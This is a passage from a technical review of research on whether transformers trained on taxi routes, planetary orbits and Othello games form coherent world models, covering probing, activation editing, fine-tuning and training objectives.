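The same failures occur in the detour test. A single forced move disturbs the position signal no more than one of the model's own moves. The damage builds up because the legal move that the model ranks lowest usually leads away from the destination. When three-quarters of moves could be replaced, 32 per cent of states had at least 40 moves behind them and at least 20 to go, compared with 0.4 per cent on training-like rides.

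Beckmann and colleagues inspected the taxi model's activations for 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the activations encoded the shared intersection correctly after both routes. Vafa and colleagues had interpreted a low score as a failure to recognise that two routes lead to the same state, but the errors came later, during the long continuations. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the same 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for destinations up to 4 moves away to 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away. More distant destinations require longer continuations, which give the model more chances to make the single error that fails a pair.

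The low score still reflects a real defect, because a model that recovers the automaton would stay consistent over continuations of any length, and this one does not. The original interpretation placed the defect at the shared corner, but the model's reading is correct there, and the model tends to lose the taxi's position later on.

### Reinforcing the position signal

If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should reduce them. Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's vector to the activations at layer 11 after every move. In the map-drawing test, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success in the detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. The added vectors gave the model no new information about the streets, so these gains must come from better use of the map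 it already had.

The repair eliminated about two-thirds of the rides with an illegal move in the map-drawing test, but only about a quarter of the failures under detours and a third of those in the compression test. Rides that ended in the wrong place are too few to explain the remaining failures, since they made up about 11 per cent of rides in a larger run without reinforcement, while 28 per cent of the reinforced rides still failed. One likely reason is that the added vector strengthens the signal without removing the noise. Another is that short random walks give a model little practice at planning a long way back within about 100 moves, as a taxi forced far off course must do. Nobody has measured how much each contributes, so the account explains illegal moves on undisturbed rides better than it explains the full loss of performance under detours.

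The model also could not apply this repair by itself, because the researchers supplied the taxi's true position by following its moves on the real map. Whether the random-walk model counts as having a coherent world model therefore depends on the ride. On rides like those in training, it represents states and their changes accurately, and its answers are consistent. On long and improbable rides, it still has the map, but its estimate of the taxi's position starts to depend on the route taken to get there.

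### The models trained on efficient routes

The other two models did much worse on the same tests. The detour figures below are for adversarial detours at a 75 per cent replacement rate.

| Test | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation works in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
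| Next intersection found by street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right exits | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Rides with no illegal move, without detours | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Detour rides completed | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

Both models track direction but show little sign of having a map, so the criticism that they lack one largely holds.

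The evidence is more mixed than the first row suggests. Vafa and colleagues' position probe was right for over 90 per cent of examples in both models. Part of the gap arises because the probe is scored on the share of examples it gets right, and many examples come from busy intersections. The reading method also matters. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a trained probe identified the position 92 per cent of the time and the nearest-average method only 54 per cent. But edits along the probe's directions teleported the taxi 21 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for edits with the averages. So a good deal of information about position is present, but these edits could not show that the model uses much of it.

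The shortest-path model finds the exact shortest route 97 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of trip. A compass and a few well-marked intersections would not be enough for that, so the model must contain a great deal of other information about the streets. This could be a large heuristic bundle, with rules tied to particular destinations or stretches of road, or a map in a format that tests designed around the random-walk model do not detect. The model's performance collapses under detours, which fits a heuristic bundle better but does not rule out a map.

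### Training a model to predict its own next state

Changing the training objective might make a model keep better track of its state. Ideally, the model would form a belief state, which *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) defines as a vector with enough information to generate the rest of the sequence with the right probabilities, without the earlier tokens. For a taxi ride, the current intersection and the destination would be enough if the next moves depended on nothing else.

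Hu and colleagues prove that even a perfect next-token predictor need not form belief states. For example, in a language of three-token sequences, the first token might be A or B at random, the second always x, and the third a repeat of the first. After the first token, the next is certain to be x, so the model's final-layer vector can contain "x comes next" and nothing else. A transformer can look back at the first token when it predicts the third, so the vector need not carry the A or B forward. Hu and colleagues prove the same for multi-token prediction, in which a model predicts each of the next several tokens at once. However many tokens it predicts, adding enough x's to the example would put the repeated token beyond them.

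Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a second task to ordinary training. A small auxiliary network receives the transformer's final-layer vector *h*ₜ and the next token *x*ₜ₊₁, and has to predict the transformer's next vector, *h*ₜ₊₁. The training loss has three parts:

*L* = *L*(next token) + λ₁ *L*(next vector) + λ₂ *L*(agreement)

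The second part measures the distance between the predicted vector and the real one. The third measures the difference between the token probabilities the two vectors lead to. For the taxi rides, the auxiliary network also predicted up to eight moves ahead by taking its own output as its next input. The transformer does not need this network after training and works exactly as before.

They prove that if a model perfectly satisfies both the next-token and the next-vector objectives, every *h*ₜ is a belief state. From *h*ₜ one can draw the next token with the right probabilities. From *h*ₜ and that token, the auxiliary network gives *h*ₜ₊₁, from which one can draw the following token, and so on to the end of the sequence. So *h*ₜ must contain all the information needed to generate the rest of the sequence with the right probabilities. In the three-token language, the vector after x must determine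 whether A or B comes next. The auxiliary network must compute that vector from the previous vector and the token x. Since x is the same in both cases, the previous vector must already distinguish them.

The theorem guarantees that the vector contains enough information, but not that it leaves out irrelevant information. A vector that stored the complete list of moves would satisfy both conditions, even though two routes to the same corner would then have different vectors. So the theorem alone does not guarantee the consistency that the compression test measures. In practice, a vector of limited size and a simple auxiliary network probably push the model towards a shorter summary, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

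### Six passes through the random walks

Teoh and colleagues trained several transformers on the random-walk rides. Each had 48 layers but only 384 dimensions per layer. They trained each model for six passes through the data because performance had not levelled off after the single pass that Vafa and colleagues used. One of the alternatives, joint multi-token prediction, models the probability of the next several tokens as a sequence instead of predicting each separately. The last column gives an estimate of how many dimensions the final-layer vectors effectively occupy.

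| Training objective | Valid routes | Compression | Valid rides under detours | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% | 160 |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% | 58 |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% | 216 |
| Next-latent | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% | 53 |

Next-latent prediction did best or tied for best on every measure. But multi-token prediction, which is not guaranteed to form belief states, matched it under detours and came close on the number of dimensions. Joint multi-token prediction had half the compression score of ordinary training but still did slightly better under detours, which weakens the case for treating compression as a measure of robustness.

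These figures are not directly comparable with those of Vafa and colleagues or Beckmann and colleagues. Teoh and colleagues used random detours, and only destinations within 50 moves of the origin, so that failures of long-range planning would not look like faults in the map. When Beckmann and colleagues retested two of these models with the original code and adversarial detours, the ordinary model completed 77.5 per cent of rides and the next-latent model 78.5 per cent. The next-latent model's advantage under detours therefore fell from ten percentage points to one. The compression scores were 0.523 for the ordinary model and 0.556 for the next-latent model.

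On that harder test, the ordinary small model beat the large random-walk model by 14 points, with the same objective and the same rides. It had seen six times as much training data, though its smaller size may also have helped. Its map was no better, since the researchers could reliably identify almost every intersection in both models. But a wrong intersection became the most active on 1.5 per cent of moves in the large model, compared with 0.6 per cent in the small one and 0.2 per cent in the next-latent model. The new objective seems to make the model track its position more reliably, though the benefit under adversarial detours was slight.

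Its advantage was much larger on a puzzle that requires reaching a goal. In a star graph, several chains of points lead out from a centre, and the model must give the path from the centre to the end of one particular chain. After the first step there is only one way onward, so a model can get almost every token right by following the links, without learning to pick the correct chain. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary transformers did no better than choosing a chain at random. The next-latent models solved close to 100 per cent of the puzzles in all three sizes that Teoh and colleagues tried.

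Teoh and colleagues also tested the auxiliary network by itself, on the task of tracking five objects through repeated reshufflings. After training on sequences of 12 tokens, their two-layer transformers failed on longer ones. The auxiliary network, which can use only the current vector and the next token, was still more than 95 per cent accurate at 36 tokens.

For the taxi models, though, Beckmann and colleagues think the training data matters most, because every random-walk model they examined had a far better map than either model trained on efficient routes. They suggest that training on long rides still far from their destination could help further, but they did not test this.

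## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction and the law of gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he had found that each moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of force that also applies to cannonballs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns the law of force. Their model predicted positions almost perfectly, but when they trained it briefly to predict forces, its predictions did not follow Newton's law. Two groups have since replied, one attributing the failure to the model's design and the other to the test.

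### How a model takes on a new task

The inductive bias probe tests how a model handles a new task, whereas the taxi tests examined the task it was trained for. A few examples can be extended to other inputs in many ways, so any learner must favour some of these ways over others. This preference is its inductive bias. If a network organises its inputs by state, after seeing a few labelled examples it should give the same label to all sequences that lead to the same state.

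The probe relies on fine-tuning, which means continuing a trained network's training on a small new dataset. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Give each state a label of 0 or 1 by flipping a coin.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences, each marked with the label of its state.
3. Record the labels that this copy predicts for other sequences.
4. Start again with new coin flips, for 100 rounds in all.

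Vafa and colleagues compare predictions for pairs of sequences rather than marking single predictions right or wrong, since the examples may allow several extensions. *Respecting state* is the share of same-state pairs that get the same label, and *distinguishing state* is the share of different-state pairs that get different labels.

For example, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of three positions, and each token moves it right (R), moves it left (L) or leaves it in place (S). The fine-tuning set has just two sequences: *R, R, L*, which ends at position 2, and *R, R, S*, which ends at position 3. Three other sequences serve as the test. *R, S* and *S, R, R, L* both end at position 2, and *S, R, R, S* ends at position 3. Two coin flips have four equally likely outcomes, and averaging over them gives these scores:

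| How the network extends the examples | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|
| By position | 1 | 0.5 |
| By last move | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Same label for everything | 1 | 0 |

The network that goes by position scores only 0.5 on distinguishing because two coin flips match half the time, but its record is still perfect. The network that goes by last move gives *R, S* the label of position 3, because *R, R, S* also ends in S. It therefore splits position 2 in two and merges part of it with position 3. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative model scores 0.

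### Two to five positions on a line

They ran this test on lines of two to five positions, with networks trained on 10 million tokens of random legal moves. Besides transformers, they tried four designs that carry a running summary from one token to the next: two older recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM) and two newer state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2). With two positions the scores were high, but they dropped as positions were added. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes the ability as fading fast as the examples became more complex. At five positions, every network's top prediction was still legal 100 per cent of the time, but the probe gave these results:

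| Network | Respecting, trained on moves | Respecting, untrained | Distinguishing, trained on moves | Distinguishing, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Learning to predict moves helped every network respect state, so the training taught the networks something about position. The transformer did worst, and training slightly lowered its score for distinguishing positions.

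Grouping positions by their legal moves probably explains part of the drop. On a line of two or three positions, each position has its own set of legal moves. On a line of five, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, so a network can predict the next token without telling them apart. The transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing positions with the same legal moves and 0.71 at distinguishing the rest. The other networks also scored lower on positions with the same legal moves, as did all five networks on Othello boards. But grouping only merges positions. The transformer often gave different labels to sequences that ended at the same position, so some other feature of the sequence must also have influenced its answers.

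### Twenty billion tokens of planetary motion

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. The stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the mass of the Sun, and the shapes of the orbits matched those of known planets around other stars. Each sequence listed the positions of the planets and the star at intervals of a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 astronomical units wide, and made each bin a token. One astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

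A transformer with 109 million weights was trained on these 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Its squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position.

In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses. These quantities vary continuously, so the probe has to test whether *similar* states get similar answers. The artificial tasks were to compute simple linear functions of the state, and a comparison model that received the true state showed how similar any two answers should be. The fine-tuned transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

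The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force itself. Newton's law gives its strength as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. In our own solar system, the researchers supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points along each planet's path, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor.

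They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in simulated systems with one planet each. The training set had 9,000 complete systems and two points from each of another 1,000, which supplied the test. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of 1,000 predictions. It returned a different formula each time:

- *F* ∝ [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂)
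- *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))
- *F* ∝ cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁))
- *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)
- *F* ∝ cos(cos(exp(*m*₂)))

Three of these do not include the distance. The comparison model, which had access to the true state and copied from the two most similar labelled examples, led to Newton's law all five times.

### What the five formulas show

The formulas are good evidence that the transformer's predictions do not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that it extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample. The five samples are random draws from one fine-tuned model's predictions, so the same computation produced all of them. If those predictions follow no short formula, the search will fit different chance patterns in each sample.

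The comparison was also uneven, because the comparison model received the planet's mass, *m*₁, directly, while the transformer could learn about it only from the two labelled points in each test system. A planet's path contains almost no information about *m*₁, because its acceleration does not depend on its own mass. But the force is proportional to *m*₁, and planet masses in the data vary by a factor of 10,000.

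Two other results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which makes the masses irrelevant, but the predictions were still poor. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths depend on both masses. This time the search returned *F* ∝ *m*₁/exp(*r*), which is still wrong, although the force now weakens with distance.

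### Language models and altered laws

The researchers tried a smaller version of the force test on three leading language models of mid-2025, since superseded. Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the force given at ten of them, and had to fill in the other values. The prompt did not say that these values were forces. Most of the answers were poor. According to the July 2025 version of the paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, symbolic regression found *F* ∝ *m*₁ for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *F* ∝ 1/(*m*₂ − 0.50) for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

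None of these formulas includes distance, but the test could hardly have shown whether the models had learned its effect. The true force varied little within most of the five systems but by more than a factor of ten between them. A formula search on such data will mostly find whatever distinguishes one system from another, and a mass can do that as well as any other variable.

Filling in unexplained numbers is a poor test of whether a model can find a law when asked to look for one, so the paper is weak evidence for the broad conclusion some commentators drew from it. The headline of The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, for example, was that AI models were not ready to make scientific discoveries. *NewtonBench* (2025) is a more direct test. Its 324 tasks, from 12 areas of physics, use altered versions of known laws, so recalling the textbook does not help. The model has to run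 experiments on a simulated system. The 11 language models tested showed a "clear but fragile" ability to discover the laws.

### Smooth coordinates and noisy contexts

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit model's failure to three design choices and proposes a change to each.

Each of the 7,000 bins has its own list of numbers, called an embedding. The embeddings start out random, so those of neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those of distant ones, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. In the trained model that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear prediction of a bin's coordinate from its embedding had an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit reconstructed this way looks like a set of fuzzy clouds. The law of gravity depends on distance, which is hard to compute from coordinates this imprecise.

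To see how the number of bins matters, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on simple waves. With *D* training tokens and *V* bins, the shortfall from a perfect map was roughly

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

By this formula, ten times as many bins require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, adding data also helped less as the dataset grew. One remedy is to use fewer bins, which reduces precision. The other is to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers, which makes nearby points similar from the start.

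Vafa and colleagues had tried plain numbers and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the way errors build up when a model predicts many steps ahead, since each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. Small errors in plain numbers grew until the simulated planet fell into its star or flew off into space. Bins limit this growth because every output must be one of a fixed set of positions. Their second change is to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learns to predict well from a slightly wrong history. Plain numbers with a suitable amount of noise outperformed bins at every dataset size they tried. Without noise, plain numbers could do worse than bins when the dataset was large, as it was in the original experiment.

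### Two positions or a hundred

These two changes produced accurate predictions but not a precise representation of force. To get that representation, Liu and colleagues had to shorten the context window, the number of past positions the model can use.

In Newton's mechanics, the two latest positions are enough to predict the next one if the pull of the star is known. For a short time step Δ*t*,

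next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δ*t*² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. In units where *G* times the star's mass is 1, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 accelerates towards the star at 1. Suppose it moves from (0.9801, −0.1987) to (1, 0) in one time step of 0.2. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). The pull shifts it by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 towards the star, to (0.9799, 0.1987), which is close to its true next position of (0.9801, 0.1987). A model given only two positions has to compute something very like this pull to predict well.

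With a hundred positions there is another way. Every point (*x*, *y*) on an ellipse with the star at its focus satisfies

*r* = *p* − *ux* − *vy*

where *r* is the distance from the star, *p* sets the size of the ellipse, and *u* and *v* set how elongated it is and which way it points. Three points are enough to find the three unknowns, and more points average out the noise. The model can then move the planet further along the curve without computing any force.

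Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity in the activations. The table gives the highest R² from any layer for each quantity.

| Quantity | Window of 2 positions | Window of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and components of the force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Axes and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Windows of intermediate length gave intermediate results. Longer windows also gave more accurate predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's.

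The experiment was easier than the original because every planet orbited a star of the same mass, so the pull depended only on the planet's position. In the original data, the stars' masses vary tenfold. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity but not the strength of its star's pull, so a model would need at least three. The experiment also relied only on probes and did not test whether the model uses the force to make predictions or to perform a new task.

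### Does fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the orbit model already contained a good deal of physics and that the fine-tuning erased it. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size. Instead of retraining it to predict forces, they left its weights alone and fitted a linear formula to the activations of its tenth block of layers. They compared this with other methods on 50 test sets unlike the training data:

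| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reading of the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear reading of the unchanged model's activations | 0.91 | 25% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 82% |

All the stars in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. After fine-tuning, the activations in the deeper layers carried less information about the planet's speed and distance. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned model predicted forces that had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true ones, as if the Sun pushed the planet away.

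Fine-tuning can also overstate what a model had already learned. In a simulated supernova, the models predicted the explosion badly, and a linear readout of the explosion's energy was off by 140 per cent on average. Fine-tuning the whole model reduced the error to 18 per cent, which suggests that the model learned to estimate the energy during fine-tuning.

These results do not show that the orbit model had found Newton's law. When Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on their linear reading, the best formula was 0.1/*r*² plus a leftover term made of sines. In one of the simpler candidate formulas, the force increased with distance. The reading also did poorly on Venus, with a correlation of about 0.4. The orbit test did not include an untrained network for comparison, and such a network's activations might also make the force easier to read than the raw coordinates do.

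Still, a correlation of 0.91 weakens the argument that a poor map in the embeddings rules out knowledge of force, since later layers can apparently correct much of the error. It is also compatible with the claim by Vafa and colleagues, which concerns what a model does when it adapts to a new task. A model that loses its physics during fine-tuning does not apply that physics to the task. But the failure then depends on the training method as well as the model, and a method that leaves the original weights unchanged can give a different result.

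### An ellipse is not a heuristic bundle

A transformer that predicts orbits by fitting ellipses would fail a test for Newton's law, but it would not be a bundle of narrow rules. Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the history of astronomy as a series of degrees of understanding. Tycho Brahe had excellent tables of planetary positions and could predict other positions by interpolation. Kepler could derive the same positions from a simple geometric model, and Newton could derive Kepler's ellipses from a law of force.

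Freeborn measures this progress partly by compression. A hypothesis captures a pattern only if describing the hypothesis and whatever it leaves unexplained takes less space than listing the data. A thousand positions of a planet in a plane are 2,000 numbers, but Kepler's model can generate them all from five: the size, elongation and direction of the ellipse, the planet's starting point and the time it takes to go round. Freeborn also requires the pattern to hold in new data from the same system. Ellipses meet this requirement for any single planet that orbits a star undisturbed.

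Such a model would even meet the definition of a coherent world model for these orbits. If the star's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and where it is on that ellipse, and vice versa. Kepler's description therefore contains the same state as Newton's in different coordinates, and two histories that lead to the same state give the same ellipse.

This creates a problem for the probe. Its simplest form depends only on whether two states are the same, so the choice of coordinates doesn't matter, but the version in the orbit experiment depends on how similar two states are in Newton's coordinates. A linear function of position and velocity can be a complicated function of the ellipse's shape, so a model that coherently fits ellipses might generalise badly from 100 examples and get a low score. A fairer test would include tasks that are simple in Kepler's terms,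 such as predicting how elongated an orbit is.

However, nobody has shown that the original orbit model fits ellipses. The evidence for ellipse fitting comes from models that received smooth coordinates. The original may fit ellipses, partially represent force, or use a heuristic bundle, and its poor force predictions do not show which.

A newer result is ambiguous in the same way. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict its own internal representations of a system instead of raw data. After the model was trained on simulated orbits, the frequencies in its representations were almost exactly proportional to *a* to the power −3/2, where *a* is the size of the orbit. This is Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's period to the size of its orbit. Any model that predicts where planets will be has to get their periods right, so the match confirms that the representation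 is accurate but doesn't show that it contains a force.

The two methods give different predictions when something disturbs the orbit. Suppose a collision knocks a planet onto a new path halfway through a window of 100 positions. A model that fits one ellipse to the whole window will mix points from two orbits, and its predictions will be wrong until enough of the old points have dropped out of the window. A model that computes the gravitational pull from the last two positions will predict correctly again two steps after the collision. For similar reasons, Liu and colleagues expect force-based models to predict better in situations far from their training data, but they did not test this.

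## Othello: a readable board and the rules that compute it

Nobody has established how the original orbit model arrives at its predictions. Researchers know much more about Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They can read the board from its activations and change its predicted moves by editing that representation. They have also found that the model computes the board using local rules, at least one of which sometimes gives a wrong result that later layers correct.

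### Flanking, flipping and the move list

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8 × 8 board. Four discs occupy the centre at the start, and Black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs, in any of the eight directions, lies between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. All the discs flanked in this way change colour. A player who has no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

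Here, rows run from A at the top to H at the bottom, and columns from 0 to 7. Suppose F2 is empty, F3 holds a white disc and F4 a black one. Black can play F2, which turns F3 black. White can play F2 only if doing so flips black discs along another line.

A list of moves shows directly which squares have discs, but not what colour they are. A disc's colour depends on every flip since someone placed it, and each flip depended on the colours of other discs at the time. A person would find the colours by replaying the game one move at a time.

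Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained transformers on such lists. The version that most later studies examine has eight layers and 25 million weights, and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input contains only the squares played, not the board or the rules. Because every legal move was equally likely in training, an ideal predictor would give each one the same probability. Li and colleagues found that the model's top choice was illegal about 0.01 per cent of the time.

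### "Black" and "white" or "mine" and "theirs"

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time at every layer, while probes with an extra layer of computation had error rates as low as 1.7 to 4.6 per cent in the deeper layers. When Li and colleagues edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predictions changed to match it. They concluded that the model represented the board internally, but in a form that linear probes could not read.

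That left room for doubt, because a more powerful probe may compute part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. In 2023 Neel Nanda's *Actually Othello GPT has a linear emergent world* removed most of the doubt by labelling discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Linear probes for these labels are more than 99 per cent accurate from about the middle of the network onwards.

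*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that this coding is natural because the model predicts moves for both players in turn, and the legal moves depend only on which discs are the mover's own.

The original linear probes failed because they couldn't compute a disc's colour from whose disc it was and whose turn it was. Let *m* be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *p* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black if *m* × *p* = +1 and white if *m* × *p* = −1. A linear probe can add multiples of *m* and *p* but can't multiply one by the other, so it would fail to recover the colours even if the model stored both numbers perfectly.

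The linear coding also made editing easier. Adding the vector for "C3 is mine" to the activations makes the model predict moves as if that disc had been flipped. To check whether the model keeps a second copy of the board, Singh and colleagues removed the directions that their probe used and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among three options, so there seems to be only one linear copy.

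The finding holds across several networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

### What happens when someone plays A4

In 2024 four researchers, two of whom later worked on Singh's study, published an interim report on how the model computes this board. Their best guess was that it uses a "bag" of independent heuristics, each concerned with a small part of the board. A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows one of these rules in detail. A single neuron in the second layer carries it out:

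*If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".*

These three squares lie directly below A4. Suppose Black plays A4 on each of two boards. On the first, A4 flanks the white discs on B4 and C4 against a black disc on D4. On the second, B4 to E4 are all white and F4 is empty, so A4 flanks nothing in this column. The move is legal there only because it flanks a white disc on B5 against a black disc on C6, along a diagonal. White moves next on both boards, so "theirs" now means black.

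| Square | First board, after A4 | Second board, after A4 | What the rule marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4 | black ("theirs") | white ("mine") | "theirs" |
| C4 | black ("theirs") | white ("mine") | "theirs" |
| D4 | black ("theirs") | white ("mine") | "theirs" |

The rule checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not the colour of the discs on them, so it is right about all three squares on the first board and wrong about all three on the second.

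The network carries out the rule in several steps:

1. A neuron in the first layer responds to the move A4 and pushes the rule's neuron to fire.
2. Three attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, pick up whether B4 appears earlier in the move list.
3. If B4 does not appear, another first-layer neuron blocks the rule's neuron, since A4 can't flank anything in this column while B4 is empty.
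4. Otherwise the rule's neuron fires and shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

The model also blocks the rule when C4 is empty, but the note does not trace how.

The note tests the rule on 50 games. In six of them, B4 or C4 was empty when A4 was played, and the neuron did not fire. It fired in the other 44. In 37 of those, both B4 and C4 were "theirs", but in the other seven, at least one was "mine". Later layers corrected the mistake in all seven games, by the fifth of the eight layers at the latest.

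This rule is a clear example of a heuristic, but even in the position where it was first found, it accounts for only 20 to 25 per cent of a change in the model's reading of C4. Two other neurons that push squares in the same column towards "theirs" also contribute. The note conjectures that the whole board comes from such rules. The report adds some indirect support, since the readings of many squares swing back and forth through the early layers, as they would if imperfect rules were competing. But it acknowledges that its evidence does not rule out a single succinct algorithm operating alongside the rules.

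### A thousand ways for a move to be legal

After representing the board, the model must still compute which moves are legal. *Othello GPT 1* (2025) describes a neuron that applies the flanking rule to one line of three squares. It fires strongly when F2 is empty, F3 is "theirs" and F4 is "mine", and it raises the probability of F2.

Each such case is a straight line of three to eight squares, with an empty square at one end, the mover's disc at the other and opposing discs in between. Each horizontal or vertical direction has 8 × (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 168 of these patterns, and each diagonal direction has 36 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 91. There are four directions of each kind, so the total is 1,036. The 2024 report found that neurons in three of the later layers detected 75 per cent of these patterns almost perfectly, and 91 per cent by a slightly looser standard.

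Singh and colleagues automated the search for neurons like these. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts how strongly the neuron fires from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. The tree explained more than 70 per cent of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. The model still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the trees' predictions, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

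Singh and colleagues also tested whether particular neurons handle particular patterns. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one straight, and switched off the neurons that matched one of them. On the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of positions with the matching pattern, compared with 8 per cent of positions with the other pattern. So the neurons do roughly what their trees describe. But the probability did not fall that far in about two-thirds of the positions with the matching pattern, and they infer that the model also has mechanisms they have not found.

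Unlike the rule about A4, any one of these patterns is enough to make a move legal. A network that detected all of them would apply the flanking rule without error. A computer program that loops over every square and direction also makes many local checks, and it still counts as having the general rule. A long list of local neurons is therefore weak evidence against an algorithm when the list is complete and each entry is correct. The rule about A4 is better evidence for heuristics because it gives wrong answers that other parts of the network have to correct.

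### A failed test of the rule account

Jim Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) looked for a more systematic process. Most attention heads attend mainly to one player's moves. Maar proposed that they copy each disc's colour from the model's own estimates at earlier moves, with more weight on recent moves and on moves where the disc flipped. In one game, the model's estimate for D3 at move 18 was white, although the disc had turned black at move 16. At the next move, the copying step seems to have used the record of that flip to correct the colour. A simplified version of this mechanism matched the real attention layers on the colour of 82 per cent of occupied squares, so Maar calls it a rough approximation.

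After the copying, the model still has to turn over the discs that the latest move flanked. Maar expected to find neurons with rules such as "one disc lies between the new disc and C2, so flip it", and identified many candidates. To test them, Maar kept only the neurons whose rules applied to the current move, replaced all the others with their average activity, and checked whether the right discs still flipped. This worked no better than replacing every neuron with its average, except in later layers, where many neurons counted as matching the move and so were kept.

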